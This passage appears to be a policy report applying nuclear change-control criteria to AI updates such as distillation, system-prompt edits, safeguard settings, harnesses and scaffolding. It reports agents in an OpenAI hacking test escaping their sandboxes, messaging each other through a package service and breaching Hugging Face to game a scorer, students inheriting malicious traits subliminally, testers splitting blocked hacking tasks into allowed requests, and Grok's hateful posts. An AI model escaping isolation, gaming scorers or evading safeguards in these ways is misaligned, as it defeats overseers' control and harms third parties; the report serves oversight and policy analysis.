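Distillation can make a student model lose refusals it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students distilled on harmless tasks became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the training prompts affected how much of their refusal behaviour they lost. Developers can also use distillation to strengthen refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including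 harmless requests, to train students that learned its safety behaviour without refusing too much.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately transferred the teacher's errors, and that random controls often matched its benefits. Because a student model may inherit these errors, a developer who replaces an approved model with its student needs to recheck any errors that were accepted in the teacher as part of the approved baseline.

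### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it only to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. In some cases, when they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than it did before training.

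The inherited trait can be harmful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) report a student that learned to give malicious responses, at a rate of 29.55 per cent. They reduced this to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of performance on the student's main task, by limiting how far training could move the student in the direction of that trait. Filtering is a weaker defence because, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, removing data with suspicious content may not control which traits the student inherits.

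Nief and colleagues think the danger is smaller than it looks. In one experiment, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent before training. The effect weakened when the LoRA rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle.

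This fragility is only partly reassuring for change control. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there because OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method. An effect that depends on the system prompt could also be absent when the developer tests the student model and appear when a customer deploys it with different instructions.

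A developer therefore can't show that a student stays below criterion (v) by inspecting the training data alone. It would have to test the student's behaviour under the system prompts that customers use, or use a method that finds inherited traits without anyone having to specify them in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes such a method and reports that it works, but the experiments used one small model and traits that showed up consistently across tasks. The method might miss a trait that appeared only in response to a trigger.

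### Distillation by outsiders

An unrelated company can also distil the developer's model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the replies. The developer has not changed anything, so the nuclear criteria would not require it to seek consent. The other company has built a new system and would need its own approval, if the law covers it at all.

A student model that an outsider distils may gain some of the teacher's abilities and refusals, but, like downloaded weights, it lacks the developer's classifiers. Hidden traits concern the original developer more directly, because in Nief and colleagues' experiments the student and teacher started as the same model, as often happens when a company distils within its own product line.

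Student models distilled by outsiders could still undermine the developer's approval. If the accepted safety case rests on the claim that only vetted users can get a certain kind of help with cyber attacks, and somebody then publishes a student model that gives the same help to anyone, part of the safety argument fails even though the developer's own system is unchanged. Australian offshore operators must revise a safety case when the knowledge behind it becomes outdated, and an AI developer under the same rule would have to do so here. The developer would also be responsible for its own decisions that make copying easier. For example, before it started showing users the model's full reasoning or the probabilities behind each answer, it would have to assess that change under criteria (i) and (v).

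## System-prompt edits and safeguard settings

Fine-tuning and distillation produce new weights. A developer can also change a deployed system's behavior without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt or adjusting the safeguards around the model.

### A prompt as an operating procedure

A reactor's closest equivalent to a system prompt is an operating procedure, the written instructions staff follow to run the equipment. American licensees evaluate changes to some procedures against the same eight criteria they use for hardware. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the criteria cover procedures that contain information described in the safety analysis report, such as how staff control a piece of equipment, but not procedures such as parking rules.

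The comparison is imperfect because reactor operators know the plant and can question an instruction that looks wrong, whereas a model may follow a bad instruction or ignore a good one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system-prompt instructions to assert false claims when it judged the claims fairly harmless.

That difference matters most when a developer replaces an automatic protection with an instruction. The NRC's guide for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59* (2001), refers them to a notice on crediting operators' actions in place of automatic ones. An AI developer would make a similar swap if it switched off a classifier and instead instructed the model in the system prompt to refuse the same requests. Unlike that instruction, the classifier can still block an answer after a user has persuaded the model to give it.

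### How far a prompt can shift behaviour

A developer can edit a system prompt quickly and with little effort, and can restore the old text within minutes. This makes it tempting to skip testing, even though the edit applies to everyone who uses the product.

For its September system card, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and then with the near-final prompt for claude.ai, its chat product. The testers left out the extra safeguards that protect live users.

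| Measure | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Conversations handled appropriately, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Conversations handled appropriately, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Conversations handled appropriately, elections | 90% | 88% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

Without the system prompt, 5.33 per cent of replies to harmful requests failed the test, compared with 0.47 per cent with it. Deleting the prompt would therefore increase failures about elevenfold, far more than the factor of two that the nuclear guidelines allow under criterion (ii). On elections, however, the difference was within the margin of error, and the prompt also caused a few refusals of harmless requests.

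The test compares a whole prompt with no prompt, so it doesn't show the effect of a single line. Anthropic describes a smaller edit made shortly before launch, which added wording to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when a user said it was. The edit only partly fixed the problem.

A company that builds on the model through Anthropic's developer interface starts without the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages but does not require it to add comparable instructions. A baseline that recorded the 99.53 per cent figure but not the prompt's text would therefore be wrong for many deployments.

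### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the version that replies on X. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

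The person who made the edit bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, and Neowin reports that the company did not name them. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI then began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on each edit. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad replies that automated systems miss. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll in May, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

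The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that fed into Grok on X and brought back instructions it had retired. They included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and claimed that Jewish surnames were linked to anti-white activism. It also insulted Turkey's president, and eWeek reports that a Turkish court restricted access to its content. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

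The May measures targeted employees who edited the prompt, and a reviewer looking for such edits could easily have missed instructions that arrived in a software update. A baseline should therefore record all the text that reaches the model before the user's request, and the developer should compare that text before and after every software release. Old prompts take up little space, so the developer could keep them all. With a full record, xAI could have rerun the Holocaust question with the prompts from before and after 14 May.

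This account of what happened in July comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming old code. Musk also gave explanations of his own. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but the underlying model had taken in too much "garbage". These explanations are compatible, because the same instruction can do more damage on one model than on another. A prompt that passed its tests on the old weights therefore needs testing again on the new ones.

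Removing the instructions did not undo all their effects either. Later that month, users asked the new version, Grok 4, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found the meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI edited the prompt again, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, highlighted a new line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok.

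### Separating style from permissions, refusals and goals

If every prompt edit needed a full evaluation, developers would spend weeks on changes to greetings. The limit on which nuclear procedures count suggests a workable line. An edit could screen out if it altered only the form of an answer, such as its length, layout or level of formality, and no statement in the baseline depended on the altered words. It would need a full evaluation if it affected any of the following:

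- permissions, for example a new line that lets a shop's assistant issue refunds without asking staff
- refusals and warnings, for example deleting the claude.ai instruction to avoid precise diet figures when a user shows signs of disordered eating
- goals, for example telling an assistant to persuade customers to keep their subscriptions

Changes of tone are the hardest edits to classify. An engineer sorting edits by subject would have put "reflect the tone and context of the post" under style, but it was one of the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts. A developer should therefore exempt a change of tone only if the developer chooses the tone, because a tone that depends on what users write lets them partly decide how the model behaves.

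Two system-prompt edits that differ by one word can need different levels of review. One tells a chatbot to reply in the same language as the post, and the other tells it to reply in the same tone. If the chatbot already answers in the user's language most of the time, and the developer has tested its refusals in every supported language, the language edit changes only the form of the answer and screens out. The tone edit needs a full evaluation because it calls for a hateful reply to a hateful post, which conflicts with the model's training to refuse. If the model sometimes follows the instruction, refusals fail more often, which could meet criterion (ii).

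The language edit would not always screen out. If the chatbot had previously answered only in English, and the developer had tested its refusals only in English, the edit would take the system outside the range the baseline covers.

A developer can't always predict a prompt's effect by reading it, so the developer should also run a short automated test on every edit, including those that screen out. For a chatbot that replies to strangers in public, the test should include hateful posts. Such a test would probably have revealed the problem with the July instructions before release.

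### One set of weights under several safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but behave very differently on hacking tasks. In Fable 5.1, a probe (a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity) screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, then answers the blocked requests on most interfaces. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a part of the Firefox browser that testers had stripped of some defences.

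According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Fable 5 also passed some requests about biology, chemistry and distillation to a substitute model, so the choice of substitute is a safeguard setting too. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, the classifier would block the same requests, but users might get better answers to them, which is relevant to criterion (iv).

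Since October, Anthropic has also offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with progressively fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every level includes its most capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports results for one of these models, Claude Opus 5.5, on a test of multistage cyber operations with 50 trials at each setting.

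| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team (authorised attacks on the customer's own or a client's systems) | 0 | 34 |

The 34 completed trials are 68 per cent of the total, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards. The classifiers therefore gave no measurable protection against a Red Team customer in this test. Anthropic still blocks some actions at that level, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise relies on vetting and monitoring customers.

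OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme removes the classifiers around a general model for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red gives them models with further cyber training. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of advanced cyber requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Removing the classifiers made little difference because Sol still refused requests itself. The retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

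Reactor licensees need approval for changes that reduce redundancy, whatever the calculated result. Daybreak Blue users have one protection fewer, so the same rule would require approval even though the rise from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent is well within a factor of two. The remaining protection was not strong, since Sol refused only 59 per cent of cyber requests in separate tests with jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

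GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, refused 91.5 per cent in those tests, but it is also much better at hacking. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer wider access later through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", so the decision is the company's. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as an Astra model. OpenAI trained it for security research, so it is a fine-tune rather than Astra with looser settings.

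### Loosening safeguards, widening access and dropping monitoring

All these changes affect a safety system even though the weights stay the same. Loosening a classifier is the simplest case, and it meets criterion (ii) once it causes a more than minimal increase in the dangerous requests let through. It can also weaken protection against requests that the developer still blocks. Testers working for Anthropic split hacking tasks into requests that Fable 5.1's rules allow individually, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, the allowed requests added little risk, but a developer making that argument should have to test it.

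Widening access can increase harm even if no individual user becomes more dangerous. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 misuses a model each year. The developer should then expect 0.1 cases a year with 1,000 users and two with 20,000, and that increase is far more than minimal under criterion (i). Relaxing the vetting rules or exceeding the numbers that the regulator has accepted is therefore a change, but admitting another customer within those rules and numbers is not.

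OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). If OpenAI flagged fewer users, many people would get a more permissive model without any edit to the weights.

Dropping monitoring does not change the model's answers, so a test that compared answers before and after would find no difference. But misuse can continue for longer before anyone stops it, which bears on criteria (iii) and (iv). Anthropic normally requires customers in its cyber programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Help Net Security reports a temporary exception for organisations that Anthropic had already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention. Under the restated criteria, that exception would need its own full evaluation, separate from the one for the reduced blocks.

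The main argument against requiring consent for any of this is that defenders need the access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. These are good reasons for a regulator to consent quickly, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the developer. Somebody has to weigh the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers, and under the nuclear rule that is the regulator's job. Anthropic already vets each customer for its least restricted level jointly with the US government.

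### Whether tightening can be exempt

Nuclear licensees can screen out a change whose only effects on safety are beneficial, whereas HSE's list of material changes includes new risk controls. The difference would have mattered when Fable 5 returned after the export ban with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the ban in over 99 per cent of cases. A nuclear engineer would probably have screened the classifier out as an improvement. The offshore rule could have required three months' notice unless the regulator agreed to less, a delay that makes little sense for an urgent fix.

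Tightening safeguards can also do harm. Fable 5.1 refused 0.45 per cent of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm with the claude.ai prompt and none without it, and some people who ask such questions need help. The monitoring that OpenAI added to Astra can stop an agent in the middle of a task. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers of the developer interface the task ends there. An agent that stopped halfway through updating a hospital's database could leave the records worse than if it had never started.

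Tightening a safeguard should be exempt when the developer adds to the existing protections without removing any, and when tests show no new failures in uses where a refusal or an interruption could hurt someone. A stricter classifier that replaces human review would not qualify, because it removes an existing protection.

An exemption also creates a problem later, because under the nuclear rule, changes that a licensee makes alone become part of the baseline. A developer that tightened a classifier would have to evaluate any return to the old setting as a loosening, which might make it hesitate to tighten at all. It could avoid this problem by recording at the outset that the stricter setting was temporary and when it would end, provided that the accepted safety argument had not come to rely on that setting in the meantime.

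## New tools, scaffolding and inference-time compute

Editing a prompt or a safeguard mostly affects how a model uses its existing abilities. A developer or customer can also increase those abilities without changing the weights, by giving the model tools, memory, copies of itself or more time to reason.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with human testers.

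ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the scaffolding a tester uses to show the model each position and pass its move back to the game. In the standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after each move and relies on the notes it saved. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between moves and replaces a long history with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

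| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

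The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings. With the reasoning setting held constant, Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness made the model work out each game again from scratch after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

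OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT, so the better harness probably removed a handicap rather than adding capability. This distinction makes little difference for change control, because a regulator who approved Astra based on the standard score would still have greatly underestimated what customers could get from it by choosing two settings.

The result is weak evidence about other kinds of tasks. These games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's score amounts to general intelligence. The games also take many moves, so losing earlier reasoning hurts a model's performance more than it would on a single chemistry question. A developer would have to run both harnesses on dangerous tasks to find out how much the choice of harness matters there.

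Changing the harness can also make a comparison between two models misleading. Many reports, including launch coverage by the technology news site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score. Under the restated criterion (viii), a developer would have to use the same harness for both versions of a model or get consent for the new harness first.

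### More reasoning can cost less

With Provider Adapter, the costs in the table fell at every step from no reasoning to max effort, probably because a model that reasons longer before each move wastes fewer moves. A rule that triggered a review when a customer's spending rose would therefore have missed a switch to the highest setting.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on the harness. Going from medium to max effort raised the score by 24.1 points in the standard harness but by only 0.2 with the Provider Adapter, because that score was already close to the highest possible. An engineer who tested extra reasoning in one harness would have learned almost nothing about its effect in the other. A developer that changes the harness and the reasoning effort at once should evaluate the changes together, as the NRC expects for linked changes to a reactor.

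### How tools, copies and time add ability

Some tools do jobs that models do badly, such as arithmetic or looking up recent facts. With a code interpreter, a model can also build more tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and keep notes. For one maze game, it first wrote a route finder, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would go.

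Parallel copies of a model can divide up a large job, or they can all attempt the same problem so that somebody can pick the best answer. The second method only works if there is a way to recognise a good answer, so extra computing helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked. Hacking is a worrying case because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

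Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They asked how much more training compute an ordinary model would need to do as well as the improved one. If a model trained with compute C and given a new tool matches a model trained with C′, then the

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

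| Improvement | Gain | Added training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | No increase |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent with memory that plans and retries | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
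| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

In another example, a small coding model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a larger one that made a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models of the GPT-3 generation and newer models are trained to reason step by step. They were also rough at the time. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they relied on had reason to choose tests that showed their methods at their best. For step-by-step reasoning, data from a different group of models gave much lower estimates. The scale also doesn't work for a task such as browsing the web, which no amount of training would let a model do without the tool. Still, the general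 finding has held up that cheap additions can improve a model as much as a much larger training run would.

More recent studies measure success rates directly. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. AISI reports that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens per task, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models did better still with more than 100 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 per cent, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. It also reports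 that models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so tests with low budgets underestimate ability, particularly on the hardest tasks.

A published capability figure therefore holds only for the token budget used to measure it. AISI also estimates, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the task would take an expert. Even under that cap, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI would need harder tasks as well as bigger budgets to find the models' limits.

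### Whether answer-time spending defeats compute thresholds

Several AI laws use training compute as a threshold for which models they cover. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that using more compute when a model answers weakens those rules. He cites an estimate that increasing this inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of three to ten. He imagines a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27.

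Ord's example is within the range of the estimate he cites. An increase of 10,000 is four tenfold steps, and if each is worth a factor of about 5.6 in training, together they are worth about 1,000. At the bottom of the range, the four steps would be worth

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81,

which would put the model at about 8 × 10^25, still above the EU's threshold but below California's.

Few customers could pay 10,000 times the normal price for every answer. That protects against some kinds of misuse, such as defrauding millions of people. As Ord points out, it protects much less against someone who wants help with a weapon and needs only a few very good answers.

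A stronger reply is that extra inference often stops helping after a few tenfold increases, and getting past that plateau takes a lot of research and engineering. Models with more training also benefit more from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the thresholds. Ord accepts both points and does not want to abandon training compute as a measure. One of his suggestions is a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though he concedes it would blur a clear line. Regulators could instead rely more on tests of what models can do with a large inference budget. Ord also sees a case for regulating companies instead of individual models.

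These replies are persuasive about which developers a law should cover, but not which updates a regulator should examine. Davidson and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that rules about training runs needed to come with rules about later improvements and deployment.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

A new tool can expand a model's access without improving its abilities. A company email account, for example, lets a model write to every customer but doesn't make it better at reasoning, so a test of ability would probably miss the change. The same test would detect the improvement in arithmetic from adding a calculator, even though a calculator gives the model no new way to affect people.

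The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began when AI agents expanded the limited access they had been given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, intending to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. But the agents could all reach one internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

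From there, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents:

- ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle datasets for Hugging Face
- took full control of at least one of the company's production machines
- obtained production credentials and some internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories

They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

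OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They had six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task.

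Memory, parallel copies and long reasoning all contributed to the incident. The message board preserved what agents had learned, and the agents that drove the incident used very large amounts of reasoning. The agents assembled a many-agent scaffold from a service that OpenAI had provided for something else, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to add one to this test.

The tasks made this more likely. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, and an engineer listing the possible harms of a hacking test might easily have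 missed that possibility.

OpenAI also had warnings that its description of the test environment was wrong. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and a makeshift message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. After the package service failed in early July, OpenAI closed some of the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled that failure did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. As at Millstone, comparing the baseline with what was happening would have revealed the problem without any test of ability. Before restarting, OpenAI should have had to show again that the agents were isolated.

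The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale, because OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made in hindsight, but they suggest that scaffolding can reduce risk as well as increase it. Replacing a developer's harness may therefore remove a safeguard, even if the new harness adds no tools.

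### Four changes under the restated criteria

Suppose a regulator has approved an assistant that only writes text. It has no tools, runs as a single copy and may use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The baseline covers only harmful advice. The developer then proposes four changes.

| Change | Criteria it may meet | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A read-only search tool | (i), (iv) | Full evaluation, but perhaps no need for consent |
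| Code execution with network access | (iii), (v), (vi) | Consent |
| A scaffold that runs many copies | (i), (vi), perhaps (vii) | Consent |
| Ten times the token budget | (iv), (vii) | Depends on the budgets in the original tests |

The developer can't screen out the search tool, because it lets the model use information that its earlier tests excluded. If the baseline tests had included web search, as Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 did, they would already cover most of the gain in ability. The developer would still have to check for bad material entering through search, such as the meme that Grok 4 picked up and gave as its surname.

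The developer would also have to check that the tool really is read-only. A request for a web page also sends text out, and the agents in July left messages in a service meant for downloads. A tool that searches the developer's stored copy of the web is safer in this respect than one that contacts any address the model chooses. With a stored copy and good test results, the developer could probably go ahead alone.

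If a developer gives code execution and network access to an assistant that could previously only give bad advice, the assistant could damage other people's computers. This is a new kind of harm under criterion (v), so the developer needs consent even if it expects the harm to be rare. A sandbox failure would also have a result not covered in the baseline, which meets criterion (vi).

The developer could split the proposal and first apply for code execution without network access, which mainly adds ability that the developer can test. It could then apply separately for network access, perhaps to a short list of approved services. A short list is better than open access, but the package service in July was also an exception of this kind, so the application should explain what happens if an agent takes over a listed service.

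**Many copies.** Suppose one agent gets past a particular control in one run out of 1,000. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 0.50.

With these invented figures, a test that reported failures per agent would show no change, although the chance of a breach had risen from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, one agent's success is enough for all of them. The developer should therefore compare failures for the whole system, and that comparison would very likely meet criterion (i). Criterion (vi) applies if the baseline rests on the assumption that agents would fail separately, much as reactor analysts assumed that a software fault would disable only one safety train.

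**Ten times the token budget.** If the original testers allowed 25 million tokens, the new limit is within the range the regulator approved and the developer needs no new consent. This is an advantage of OpenAI's practice of testing at its most capable settings. If the testers stopped at 2.5 million, the model could now solve for the first time some of the tasks that models in AISI's tests solved only above 10 million. The developer would have to repeat its dangerous-capability tests at the new limit, then apply for consent if the results met criterion (iv) or (vii).

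A limit on each task is also easy to evade. A customer who wants ten times the compute can send the same request ten times and keep the best answer, or divide the job among ten agents. The baseline should therefore limit the total compute one customer can use for one purpose, as far as the developer can identify both, and the tests should account for repeated attempts.

The offshore test gives similar answers in fewer steps. HSE's examples of material changes include more complex operations and new types of combined operation, which fit the many-agent scaffold and the network connection well. A larger compute budget would be material if the accepted argument relied on the model not being capable enough to cause a particular harm. The search tool might or might not be material.

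### Changes that customers make

In many products, the developer never sees these proposals because a customer makes the change. Davidson and colleagues identified this difficulty in 2023. Many companies can improve a frontier model, even though very few can afford to train one.

A reactor licensee is responsible for its contractors' work, as Edison was for Mitsubishi's faulty model. The same rule would make the bank with an AI assistant responsible for the whole system, so no party could shift the blame to another. But the bank can't test a model it rents for dangerous capabilities, and it has even less insight into the weights than Edison had into Mitsubishi's calculations.

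It is better to divide screening by whether a change affects ability or access. The developer should screen everything it offers customers that affects ability, including reasoning settings, memory features, built-in tools and the number of copies. It should assume customers will use the strongest combination. Any customer can turn on the two settings that tripled Sol's score, so OpenAI's baseline has to include them. A customer who then chooses a setting within the approved range is operating the system as described and doesn't need to screen the choice. Ord notes that users who can pay for more inference get a more capable system, so the developer should test the most expensive tier rather than the typical one.

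The customer should screen access, because the developer usually can't know what a connection leads to. To the developer, a link to the bank's account database may look the same as a link to a list of branch opening hours. The bank knows whether the assistant can change records or only read them, and whether the assistant's password also opens other systems. The bank should also check whether two agents that are meant to work separately can write to the same place.

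Some customers will go beyond the approved range, for instance by using another company's scaffold to run 500 copies when the developer tested ten. A customer who does this has made the change and should not put it into use until somebody has evaluated it. Few customers could evaluate it themselves, so the developer would have to either extend its own tests and approval to cover the new scaffold or block it.

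A developer can block a risky use only if it notices it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor the requests and answers passing through their interfaces and cut off risky uses. This should work fairly well against a customer who runs hundreds of copies from one account. It works less well if the customer spreads them over several accounts or mixes models from different developers, since no single developer then sees the whole system. The rules would have to require the customer to tell each developer about the arrangement and give a regulator the power to inspect it.

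Once a model's weights are published, nobody can block new tools or scaffolding. The developer's last chance to screen for ability is before release, so it should test with the best tools and scaffolding then available and leave a margin for better ones. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability that would be dangerous. Anyone who later connects the model to a network or a set of credentials would still have to screen that access.

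## Measuring whether an update raises risk more than minimally

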